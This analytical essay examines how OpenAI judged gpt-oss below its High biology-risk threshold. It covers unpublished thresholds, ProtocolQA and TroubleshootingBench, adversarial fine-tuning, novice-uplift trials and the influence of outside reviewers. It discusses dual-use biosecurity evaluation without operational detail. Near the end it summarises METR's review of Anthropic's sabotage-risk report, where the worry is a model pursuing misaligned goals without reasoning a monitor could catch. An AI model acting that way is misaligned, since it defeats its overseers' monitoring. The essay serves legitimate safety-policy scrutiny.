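OpenAI may have set its thresholds at levels other than the expert baselines. For example, ChatGPT agent scored higher than o3 on ProtocolQA, so a threshold between their scores would separate them. The decisions also fit a ranking with the agent somewhat above o3, gpt-oss generally below o3, and the threshold for High just above o3. But this ranking depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High, and OpenAI has not published the criteria for that judgement either.

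OpenAI also handled doubt differently in the two decisions. In July, it treated the agent as High without "definitive evidence" that the agent had crossed the threshold, even though the agent scored below the experts on ProtocolQA. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and in August OpenAI cited protocol debugging as the area where the model fell short.

There were reasons to treat the agent more cautiously, since it was better at combining sources and specialists had found it useful in hands-on testing. But caution was also easier in July, because OpenAI could add safeguards to the agent. A High classification for gpt-oss would have made its release very hard to justify. Clear criteria would have shown whether OpenAI required the same level of confidence in both cases.

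The most explicit criterion OpenAI published for gpt-oss in biology was for TroubleshootingBench. In the model card, OpenAI calls the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% an "indicative threshold". It gives expert baselines for the other biology tests but doesn't say whether they are also thresholds. METR's objection still applies, because a threshold for one test doesn't show how OpenAI combines the results of all five tests.

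The new test made the classification less dependent on ProtocolQA. Even if the fine-tuned gpt-oss had matched the experts on ProtocolQA, it would still have fallen short on TroubleshootingBench. But the two tests measure similar skills, so better training would probably raise both scores. Failing both is therefore weaker evidence than failing two unrelated tests. OpenAI also doesn't state whether it chose the 80th percentile before seeing how the models performed. The choice mattered for o3, which was only about four points below the threshold.

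### The recommendation to drop ProtocolQA

METR wanted OpenAI to justify its use of ProtocolQA, but another reviewer, probably SecureBio or Daniel Kang, wanted OpenAI to remove it from the thresholds, saying that the test only imperfectly covered the real-world risk of troubleshooting. For example, its questions clearly describe what went wrong, but a novice in a laboratory might not know which details to report or be able to carry out the suggested fix.

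The effect of dropping ProtocolQA depends on OpenAI's unpublished rule. If a model must pass every test, dropping one that models do badly on makes High easier to reach. Both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat at least the lower baselines on the other three original tests, so under that rule, without ProtocolQA, only TroubleshootingBench would have kept them below High. If passing any one test is enough, dropping ProtocolQA can only make High harder to reach. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear which effect the reviewer wanted.

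OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave "a unique safety signal" despite its limits, and that removing it would leave a major gap. This argument weakened once OpenAI had TroubleshootingBench, which it describes in the same appendix as similar to ProtocolQA. Still, the tests are not interchangeable, because TroubleshootingBench focuses on practical details that scientists learn by doing the work, such as how to homogenise tissue.

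OpenAI also argued that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. That is reasonable, because a developer that changes its criteria during an assessment could fit them to the results. OpenAI did add a new test and threshold during the same assessment, but this is easier to defend than removing a test, since readers can still see the old results.

OpenAI kept using ProtocolQA after the gpt-oss release. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats that model as High in biology, although every model in the comparison scored below the 54% expert baseline on ProtocolQA. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) has sections on both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI did not require a model to match the experts on ProtocolQA before treating the model as High, so when it called the test a "required component" of the assessment, it probably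 meant that it had to run the test.

### Pre-registration

Scientists pre-register a study by recording their hypothesis and method of analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder for them to choose an analysis that gives the result they want. A developer can do the same with a risk threshold. If OpenAI had recorded before a test that 42% on ProtocolQA would count as evidence of High capability, and a model then scored 43%, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that the threshold had always been 54%.

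How much this protects against bias depends on who can see the record. An internal record can restrain the staff who run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can compare it with the results. People outside the company have to trust its claim that the record exists and that nobody changed it. They also can't tell whether the threshold was sensible, since a developer could honestly pre-register a score that no dangerous model is likely to reach.

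Outsiders who see a threshold before testing can object while there is still time to change it, and can later check whether the developer kept to it. If they see it only after the release, they can still make that check, provided they trust the recorded date.

METR would ideally like developers to publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when a developer adds new benchmarks, so it suggests that the developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shared the concrete figures with the public or external reviewers before running any evaluation that used them.

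OpenAI could have shared its criteria with the gpt-oss reviewers before testing the models, without publishing them. It could have shown METR the existing biology thresholds, under the same non-disclosure agreement, before running the gpt-oss experiments. For TroubleshootingBench, it could have tested the human experts first, then told the reviewers the threshold before testing the models.

### The case for holistic judgement, and the case against

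ProtocolQA shows why a rigid rule can go wrong. If OpenAI had classed a model as High for beating at least one expert baseline on each of the four biology tests, correcting o3's score would have moved o3 from High in April 2025 to below High in July, although the model had not changed. Someone exercising judgement could instead have discounted the April score because of the suspected contamination.

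The opposite error is also possible. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on pathogens and molecular biology, the system apparently changed. OpenAI reports in the system card that it began answering after one short reasoning step instead of searching and working through a long series of actions, and that its scores on the selected questions fell below o3's. Under a mechanical rule, those scores would count as evidence of weakness, even though a person who knew what had happened would give them less weight.

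Even an accurate test measures only a proxy for the risk. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rely on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might develop a biological weapon. A precise cut-off can make such an assessment look more certain than it is. The evidence also changes as people find better ways to use a model, so a threshold suited to one set of tools may be wrong for another.

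Developers can also game fixed thresholds. A developer that knows the threshold might stop trying to improve a model's score while it is still safely below the threshold, or choose tests on which the model is likely to do badly. A safety group using holistic judgement can account for weak effort or poorly chosen tests. But the risk of gaming is not a good reason to keep thresholds secret. The developer already knows them, so secrecy would not prevent gaming and would make it harder for others to notice.

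The main objection to holistic judgement is that outsiders can't check the conclusion. As the comparison of o3, gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent shows, the same pattern of results against expert baselines can lead to different decisions. Judgement made OpenAI more cautious about the agent, but a company that wants to release a model could also use it to explain away a worrying score, and readers would have difficulty telling whether the explanation was sound.

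OpenAI's disclosure rules only partly solve this problem. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for major deployment decisions, though it may summarise or redact them. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the policy for not discussing the details of the capability tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published many results and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion, but not how the group weighed the evidence. OpenAI should have a fuller explanation internally, because the Framework commits it to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning.

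OpenAI could publish its thresholds and still use judgement. Under the Framework, the thresholds are only indicative, so the Safety Advisory Group can depart from them when a test is faulty or other evidence is more persuasive. Publication would let outsiders see when it had done so and ask why. The problems with fixed rules are a good reason not to follow test scores automatically, but they don't justify keeping the thresholds private.

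### Whether OpenAI has since published its thresholds

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's and the European Union's rules on advanced AI. The document does not include the biology thresholds METR asked for. It again refers to performance levels set in advance and to a holistic judgement of all the evidence, but gives no scores. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

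The new document has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High in biology and chemistry. The tiers' examples suggest why OpenAI values tests like ProtocolQA. A Tier 1 model can troubleshoot common failures, while a Tier 2 model gives expert-like information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". OpenAI describes the tiers as quantifying a model's capabilities, but it doesn't specify how well a model must troubleshoot to reach the next tier.

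OpenAI is clearer about how it handles doubt. It writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The ChatGPT agent decision fits that description. By the same standard, the question for gpt-oss seems to be whether the evidence was strong enough to rule out High capability, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much evidence that takes.

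OpenAI also promises to publish and justify material changes to the new framework within 30 days. The framework does not include the test thresholds, so OpenAI could apparently change them without publishing or justifying the change. METR's compromise would require OpenAI to disclose such changes before testing.

OpenAI's policy may soon change more substantially. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, and the announcement still linked to the company's 2025 post about the Framework. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version.

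## What the review did not test

Published thresholds would have shown how OpenAI interpreted its test scores, but not whether those scores predict what people can do in a laboratory or whether a model just below OpenAI's High capability level is safe to release openly. The reviewers could not settle either question, because OpenAI's scope rules excluded the release decision from their review and left no time for laboratory studies. A reader could therefore accept every experiment in the paper and still think that releasing gpt-oss was a mistake.

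### Greenblatt's doubts about "below High"

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the biology results in August 2025. He welcomed the outside review, found the choice of reviewers reasonable, and was fairly happy with the tests, given what he considered a low or moderate effort at elicitation. But he did not think the tests ruled out High capability, and he could not tell whether the reviewers thought they did. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would count as High in hindsight. Greenblatt's figure for o3 was about 35%.

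Greenblatt's figure for o3 is more awkward for OpenAI than his figure for gpt-oss, because OpenAI argued that o3 was below High and that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. Greenblatt also thought gpt-oss was less likely than o3 to be High, but he doubted that o3 was below High. If gpt-oss could be High only when o3 was too, his figures imply a 71% chance (0.25 / 0.35) that gpt-oss was High if o3 was. In that case, if OpenAI was wrong about o3, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss too. The reviewers could do little about this, because OpenAI had classified o3 in April and had not published its criteria.

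Greenblatt also guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, compared with no release. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills two million people would give the same number. He thought the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer releasing such models. He still tentatively supported the release, because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the longer term and thought safety researchers would find the model useful. These are one person's judgements, but they illustrate how a marginal risk that looks small in test scores could still mean many deaths. His support for the release also depends on its benefits, which METR did not assess.

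Other commenters answered that gpt-oss was less capable than its scores suggested. They reported that it did worse than o4-mini and the largest Qwen models on unusual or private tests, and that it often made things up. Zvi collected similar complaints about its tool use and limited world knowledge, and a warning that some companies hosting the model had set it up badly. Greenblatt accepted that the model might be weaker than it looked, since he had considered only benchmark results.

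This is a reasonable argument about tests whose questions, or similar ones, are public, because a developer can train a model to do well on them. It is less convincing for TroubleshootingBench, where the protocols were unpublished and gpt-oss had its clearest lead over other open-weight models. The complaints also concerned the released model, while OpenAI's estimate was for a version that an attacker had improved.

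### When every step is small

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues warn that many such small steps can add up to High capability.

On TroubleshootingBench, that could happen within two releases. The tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7%, 7.3 points above its closest open-weight rival. If each of the next two open-weight models improved on the last by the same amount, they would score 33.0% and 40.3%. The second would pass OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%, yet each developer could truthfully say that its step was no bigger than OpenAI's.

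Zvi made this objection at the time, writing that OpenAI had built a better and cheaper model and released it because the improvement on existing models was small enough, and that this process "can then repeat". He still thought OpenAI had asked the right two questions, as long as a bad answer to either would have stopped the release. The absolute test limits how far the process can go, but only for developers that apply one. The marginal test sets no such limit, and OpenAI's version asked only whether the release would "significantly advance the frontier", without specifying how large an advance would be acceptable.

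The best defence of the marginal test is that withholding a model does little good when equally dangerous ones are already available. David Manheim, who generally opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models, defended the release of gpt-oss on these grounds. He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than other companies' unmonitored models, which he said "can already enable bioterrorism". His defence therefore assumes a high absolute risk, and gives no reassurance that open-weight models are safe.

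Whether the small increases from each release add up also depends on how other developers respond. If they would release their models whatever OpenAI did, gpt-oss doesn't affect later releases. But if they also apply the marginal test, comparing each new model with the best one available, gpt-oss raises the level that the next developer can match. The test is therefore weakest when many developers use it.

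### A company that retrains the model

METR gives an example of a risk that OpenAI did not ask it to consider. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker could do major retraining on gpt-oss and publish the new weights. The start-up might only want a better research assistant, but anyone who downloaded the weights would get the model's biological skills without paying for the training.

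A biology company might have more data than the attacker in OpenAI's paper, including years of its own laboratory records, which OpenAI's small training sets lacked. Because OpenAI's own data added so little, its experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger and better collection.

Major retraining could also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini is weak evidence about how much that would add. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous text, and if it had also used that filter for o4-mini, comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini could not show what the filter had removed. Greenblatt suspected that the filtering had done very little, but he put the chance of a large effect at 40%. If the effect was large, a company that trained the model on a lot of biology text might gain more than OpenAI's results suggest.

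Such a company could retrain DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 instead, so releasing gpt-oss probably added little marginal risk, although it is much cheaper to run than the largest of these models. The alternatives do not reduce the absolute risk. Responsibility for any harm would also be hard to trace. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries. They counted more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face.

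### From test scores to the laboratory

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by what novices could do with a model's help, but its tests measure what the model can answer by itself. The best direct evidence on the difference comes from a randomised trial that was under way when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that imitate the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

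The main result was how many people completed the three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference to it. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. On cell culture, a basic skill, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

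So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

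The trial is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss. Participants could use o3 from the first day, and the tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. If o3 and several other leading models together gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss would probably not have given them much more. The result is also some evidence against Greenblatt's 35% estimate for o3, which he gave before the result was known.

Many experts had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success with models and 12% without. According to an account by one of the trial's organisers, published by METR (2026), several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

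But the trial measured ordinary use, and OpenAI was trying to estimate a worst case. Hong and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper when they warn that their results may not suit that purpose. Their participants had four hours of training in using the models, none of which had been fine-tuned for the work. Of the participants with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong. A more motivated person might learn to use a model better, and other people might build tools that make it easier to use.

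#### Why good answers did not bring success

A second study found a much larger effect when novices only had to answer questions or work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the four SecureBio tests used on gpt-oss. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tests, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

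Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how well a novice would do with its help, even on the same questions. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that tests like OpenAI's measure something novices can use, but that much of the advantage in written answers does not carry over to successful experiments.

One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn from a demonstration. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that scores better on written tests may not be much more dangerous when a novice uses it.

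Later work by SecureBio makes that conclusion less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Better models can correct such mistakes, so the trial's result may not hold for long. gpt-oss dates from the same period as the models in the trial and may make similar mistakes unless someone trains it not to.

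SecureBio also questions how much inexperience protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High largely because the model struggled to debug complex protocols, but if the paper is right, a novice might not need that help. Cell culture, where the trial came closest to finding a significant benefit, is one of the more basic skills.

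Researchers have not settled how well written tests predict laboratory results. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announced a grant to study this question.

#### Could OpenAI have waited for a trial?

The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR reports that it took a team of four more than a year. OpenAI could afford such a trial but could not fit one into a three-week review. METR's organiser suggests that developers keep using quick tests for each new model, and that researchers run large trials about twice a year to check whether the tests are still informative. If a trial shows more danger than expected, the developer can strengthen its safeguards. The organiser acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that a developer can't reverse. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the trial has to come before it.

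A developer could gain time by releasing the model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend giving people limited access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses before it publishes the weights. OpenAI could have offered gpt-oss through its own servers while researchers studied it. But comparable open-weight models were already available, so waiting might have prevented little harm. The strength of this marginal-risk argument depends on how much better gpt-oss was than those models.

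### Outside tests of gpt-oss

Since 5 August 2025, anyone with enough computing power has been able to fine-tune gpt-oss and check OpenAI's estimate. A score higher than OpenAI's would show that OpenAI had not reached the worst case, but a failure to match its scores would prove little, because OpenAI probably had better training methods than most outside groups.

Dombrowski and colleagues published some of the tools for such a check for anyone to use, but they tested older models, so their results neither confirm nor correct OpenAI's scores. For fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own paper and model card. They also explain that outside results would be hard to compare with OpenAI's because there is no standard procedure, and scores can change a great deal with the training data, the settings and the way testers draw out the model's abilities. Most research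 has looked at fine-tuning, although people can also modify a model in other ways, such as merging it with another one.

### Open-weight models after August 2025

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models available one summer, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on biology and cybersecurity tasks. SaferAI found that it trailed two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by no more than a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so an attacker would not have to remove its refusals before using it for such work.

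OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since GPT-5. An open-weight model a few months behind GPT-5.5 may therefore have reached the level at which OpenAI would apply that label, although SaferAI used its own tests and OpenAI often applies the label as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues warned about this outcome, and it came about within roughly a year. gpt-oss did not necessarily cause it, since Chinese developers were already making rapid progress.

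The marginal risk from gpt-oss falls as better models appear, because attackers have less reason to choose it. Its absolute risk can still rise as people find better training data and build better tools for the same weights. OpenAI's finding of small marginal risk has therefore stayed more accurate than its estimate of the worst case.

A comparison with existing models also leaves out any help that gpt-oss gave to later ones. Zvi considered this the main practical downside of the release. Developers can train a new model on the output of an existing one, a process called distillation, and gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full. He expected Chinese companies to use gpt-oss to learn from OpenAI's methods and narrow the gap with American models. The later progress of Chinese models is not enough to confirm this prediction, but if it was even partly right, OpenAI underestimated the marginal effect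 of the release by looking only at what gpt-oss itself could do.

Few other developers have reported comparable tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by modifying its model, and the researchers knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They note that developers may run tests without publishing them. Their survey covers models released up to October 2025. More recently, The Next Web reported that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

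OpenAI has not always tested its closed models this rigorously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss, seeking outside advice and saying which recommendations it had adopted. But he also said, in comments quoted by Zvi, that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, had not done it, and had then quietly removed the promise.

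## How far the reviewers influenced the work and the decision

There is good evidence that the reviewers influenced the wording of the paper, and fairly good evidence that they influenced the experiments. There is much less evidence that they influenced the measured results or the SAG's conclusion, and almost none that they influenced the decision to release the model. Adler noted with approval that OpenAI sought outside advice on gpt-oss, but this doesn't show how much the advice changed.

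The reviewers' influence is the difference between what OpenAI did and what it would have done without them. An accurate list of adopted recommendations can't establish that difference, because a company may adopt a suggestion it was already planning to carry out, in which case the advice made no difference.

### The wording of the paper

OpenAI and METR agree that OpenAI clarified parts of the paper in response to the review. METR could judge this well because it had read both an early draft and the published version. Both have a reason to say the review helped, since OpenAI benefits from looking responsive and METR from looking useful. But METR also criticises OpenAI's response, which makes it more believable when it credits OpenAI with improvements.

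METR credits its review most explicitly in its account of ProtocolQA, where it writes that OpenAI explained what the test added "as a result of our recommendation". The review probably also led to the paper's sentence about a holistic process. METR quotes that sentence as the answer to its request for clear criteria, and OpenAI says it edited the paper in response to that request.

Readers can't check how far the reviewers influenced the work, because OpenAI keeps its drafts confidential and had METR remove a reference to the differences between the draft and the published paper. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote to its post, calling it the only material edit. METR also said that it did not change its conclusions or takeaways after OpenAI reviewed the post, and that its earlier report on GPT-5 went through a similar process.

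METR's statement about its conclusions is credible because, in the published post, METR still finds that OpenAI only partly met the request and criticises the company for keeping its thresholds private. If OpenAI had been trying to soften METR's verdict, that criticism would have been the obvious thing to remove.

Readers don't have the evidence to tell how OpenAI changed the draft. If OpenAI added an explanation that the draft lacked, METR's advice made the paper clearer. If it cut something more specific, the paper became less informative while METR was asking for more detail. METR knows which of these happened, if either did, but it can't tell anyone without OpenAI's permission.

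### The experiments

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers' feedback "led to changes in the final adversarial fine-tuning process". METR's account supports this, and both organisations identify a specific change involving biology protocols in which o3 had inserted errors.

Wallace and colleagues give a different reason for building that dataset. They write that their initial experiments had shown debugging protocols to be the skill where performance was furthest below that of the human experts, and they don't mention the reviewers there. The two explanations are compatible, because the reviewers had read OpenAI's preliminary results for o4-mini and may have noticed the same weakness in them as the researchers did. In that case, the researchers might have built the dataset anyway, and the reviewers' advice would have confirmed a plan or brought it forward.

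It is also unclear whether the reviewers prompted the correction of ProtocolQA. o3's lower score had already appeared in the ChatGPT agent system card on 17 July 2025, and nobody has published the dates of the gpt-oss review, so OpenAI may already have been doing that work for the agent.

OpenAI credits the reviewers for its test of best-of-k sampling in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues describe it as one of several extra methods they tried "to be even more thorough". Another of those methods, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an older model, is not among the adopted recommendations, so the researchers apparently also looked for stronger techniques on their own initiative.

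Even so, the reviewers probably changed the experiments. OpenAI says so in two places, METR agrees, and OpenAI ran its published gpt-oss experiments after receiving the advice. It is unclear how many of the changes OpenAI would have made anyway, and this uncertainty matters most for the largest change.

### When did work on TroubleshootingBench begin?

TroubleshootingBench, the test built from unpublished laboratory protocols, is the most substantial item on OpenAI's list of adopted recommendations and the hardest to fit into the review's timetable, because reviewers could only recommend work OpenAI could do in 14 business days.

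OpenAI had to recruit suitable scientists and collect more than 100 protocols from them. If each protocol came with three questions, other experts had to check more than 300 questions before OpenAI made its selection. Twelve more experts then took the test. If each answered all 52 questions, someone had to grade 624 answers before OpenAI could compare the models with people.

The order of the steps is a bigger obstacle to a fast start than the amount of work, because many scientists can write protocols at the same time. The experts couldn't take the test until OpenAI had chosen the questions, and OpenAI couldn't choose them until the scientists had submitted their protocols and others had checked them. A schedule of three days for recruitment, four for writing, three for checking and selection, and four for the human baseline would use up all 14 days even if nothing went wrong. OpenAI might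 have managed it if it already had enough scientists under contract. It had previously recruited 19 for the ProtocolQA baseline.

The dates leave just enough time for this. There were 16 full business days between Friday 11 July, when Altman announced the second delay, and the release on Tuesday 5 August. If OpenAI had started on the Monday after the announcement, the 14 business days would have ended on 31 July. But neither OpenAI nor METR connects the 14-day rule to those dates, and the review may have begun earlier, which would have left more time.

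The available documents don't give a start date for the test. Wallace and colleagues say only that they are reporting results on it for the first time. OpenAI did not include it in the ChatGPT agent system card of 17 July, which suggests that it wasn't ready by then, though work on it may have begun. The paper's bibliography has some earlier dates, including an access date of 16 May 2025 for two web pages. Both pages are about hacking exercises, and the entries could have come from an older document, so they don't help to date a biology test.

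METR describes the recommendation as a request for "additional robustness checks on ProtocolQA". The normal response would be to look for flaws in the existing test, and METR credits OpenAI with doing that. Building a second test from scratch goes well beyond the request, and would be a more natural response if OpenAI already had a suitable test in preparation. Another reviewer may have asked for a new test more directly, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a request.

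In the model card, however, OpenAI lists "a new uncontaminated protocol debugging evaluation" among the things it did when it acted on the recommendations. Its verb, "implemented", could mean that it created the test in response to the review or that it added an existing project to the gpt-oss assessment.

The second reading seems more likely, given the steps involved and the short deadline, but the evidence is circumstantial. Even on that reading, the reviewers had some influence if OpenAI would otherwise have saved the test for a later model. If OpenAI had always meant to use the test for gpt-oss, the reviewers had almost no influence on the most important new evidence in biology. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the date it first asked a scientist for a protocol.

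### The measured results

Even if the reviewers changed the experiments, the scores may have stayed much the same. The cleanest way to find out would have been to train gpt-oss twice from the same starting point, with and without the reviewers' changes, and give both versions the same tests. OpenAI reports no such comparison. It had little reason to make one, since it was trying to produce the most dangerous model it could, and a second run without the changes would have cost money without serving that aim.

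The published results suggest that the review's effects were small. All the biology data together added 2.6 points on ProtocolQA, so the planted errors probably added no more than that, unless some of the other data lowered the score. Best-of-k sampling also added little. The largest visible change may have been in the score of another model, o3, which fell by about four points on ProtocolQA, but the review may not have caused that drop.

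Any changes to the training settings could have mattered more than the new data or not at all, and their effect is impossible to estimate without scores from before and after.

OpenAI has not published the scores from its early trial of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, which are the closest thing to results from before the review. The o4-mini used for comparison in Wallace and colleagues' paper was trained only to stop refusing. The earlier scores would at least have let readers compare how much the original method added on a model of similar ability with how much the revised method added on gpt-oss.

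### The Safety Advisory Group's conclusion

The SAG received METR's recommendations along with OpenAI's test results. Its members could have read the criticism and asked the researchers to respond to it, or given the biology scores less weight because of it, but there is no public evidence that they did any of this. The model card states the group's conclusion three times in almost the same words, each time without the reasoning.

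The published scores suggest that the SAG would have reached the same conclusion without the review. The requested changes to training and tools were likely, if anything, to raise gpt-oss's scores, so without them the model would probably have scored further below the experts. Without the correction to ProtocolQA, gpt-oss might have scored a few points higher, but not enough to close its gap of about 14 points with the median expert. Without TroubleshootingBench, the SAG would have had one test of protocol debugging instead of two, and the model scored below the experts on both. These are inferences from the scores, and the SAG may have given weight to evidence that OpenAI has not published.

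A review can be useful even if it doesn't change the conclusion. Before OpenAI trained the model on planted errors, it could not know that the gain would be small. If the score had risen above the experts', the SAG would have faced a much harder decision. Because the extra experiments the reviewers advised could have produced evidence against OpenAI and didn't, the SAG had better grounds for its conclusion than it would have had without them.

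#### No published verdict from the reviewers

OpenAI's descriptions of the review suggest more agreement than the reviewers have expressed. In the model card, the company says it engaged them to "review and validate" its method. In November 2025, it wrote that the process had shown "the value of methodological confirmation" and that focusing outsiders on "confirmation of the claims" had been more productive. A reader could conclude from this that the reviewers had confirmed that gpt-oss was below High.

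None of the three reviewers says in the main public documents that the tuned model stayed below High. METR's most favourable finding, that OpenAI at least partly addressed its six high-urgency recommendations, concerns OpenAI's response to advice rather than the model's capability. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the tuned model less reliable than o3, but SecureBio would also have needed a view on o3 to draw a conclusion about High from that comparison. Daniel Kang has published no statement on either OpenAI's response to advice or the model's capability.

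OpenAI asked the reviewers for recommendations, not for a ruling on the model's risk level, so their silence on that question isn't evidence of disagreement. OpenAI has good support for saying that the reviewers helped improve its method, but without their view on the risk level, it has no published support for saying that they confirmed its conclusion.

### The decision to release

Any influence on the release itself would have been even more indirect. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, so its advice could have affected the decision only through the evidence or the SAG. The clearest public link between the evidence and the decision is in the 2025 version of the paper. Wallace and colleagues write in the abstract that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and repeat the point in the introduction.

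In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wallace and colleagues say only that, given the results, they expect the release to add little harm. The abstract no longer says that the results influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers could hold this belief without having had any say in the release, and OpenAI could have released the model for commercial reasons whatever they believed.

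The wording may have changed to keep the submission anonymous. ICLR's reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a submission, and "Our decision to release the model" would have identified the researchers as OpenAI employees. The opening sentence also changed, from "releasing gpt-oss" to "the OpenAI gpt-oss model", which is how an outsider might put it. New findings don't seem to explain the change, since both abstracts describe the method in the same words and draw the same comparisons with o3 and other open-weight models. If anonymity is the reason, OpenAI has not taken back its earlier statement. Either way, the later abstract provides no evidence about the release decision.

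Even the stronger wording doesn't establish much about the reviewers. "Contributed" means the results were one factor among others, not that worse results would have stopped the release. Neither abstract mentions the outside review. The reviewers could have affected the decision through the experiments only if their advice changed the results and that change mattered to the people deciding. The published scores give little sign of either.

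In its November 2025 post, OpenAI claims only that the reviewers' feedback on gpt-oss changed the fine-tuning process. It introduces the same post as an explanation of, among other things, how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", and it says that the work of specialists who tried out ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 formed part of the overall assessment for deployment.

### What METR published about Anthropic

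METR's work with Anthropic provides clearer evidence of a reviewer's influence. On 28 October 2025, five days after its post on gpt-oss, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts by itself, against its developer's intentions, in ways that later help cause a catastrophe.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It judged 16 of the report's claims separately, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be following misaligned goals by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR thought this was unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk.

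METR also documented how the report changed. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine and three. Some of the remaining issues were new, so more than 11 of the original ones had gone. In one case, Anthropic had at first said that training put negligible pressure on Opus 4 not to reveal its real reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No account this complete is available for any of the gpt-oss recommendations.

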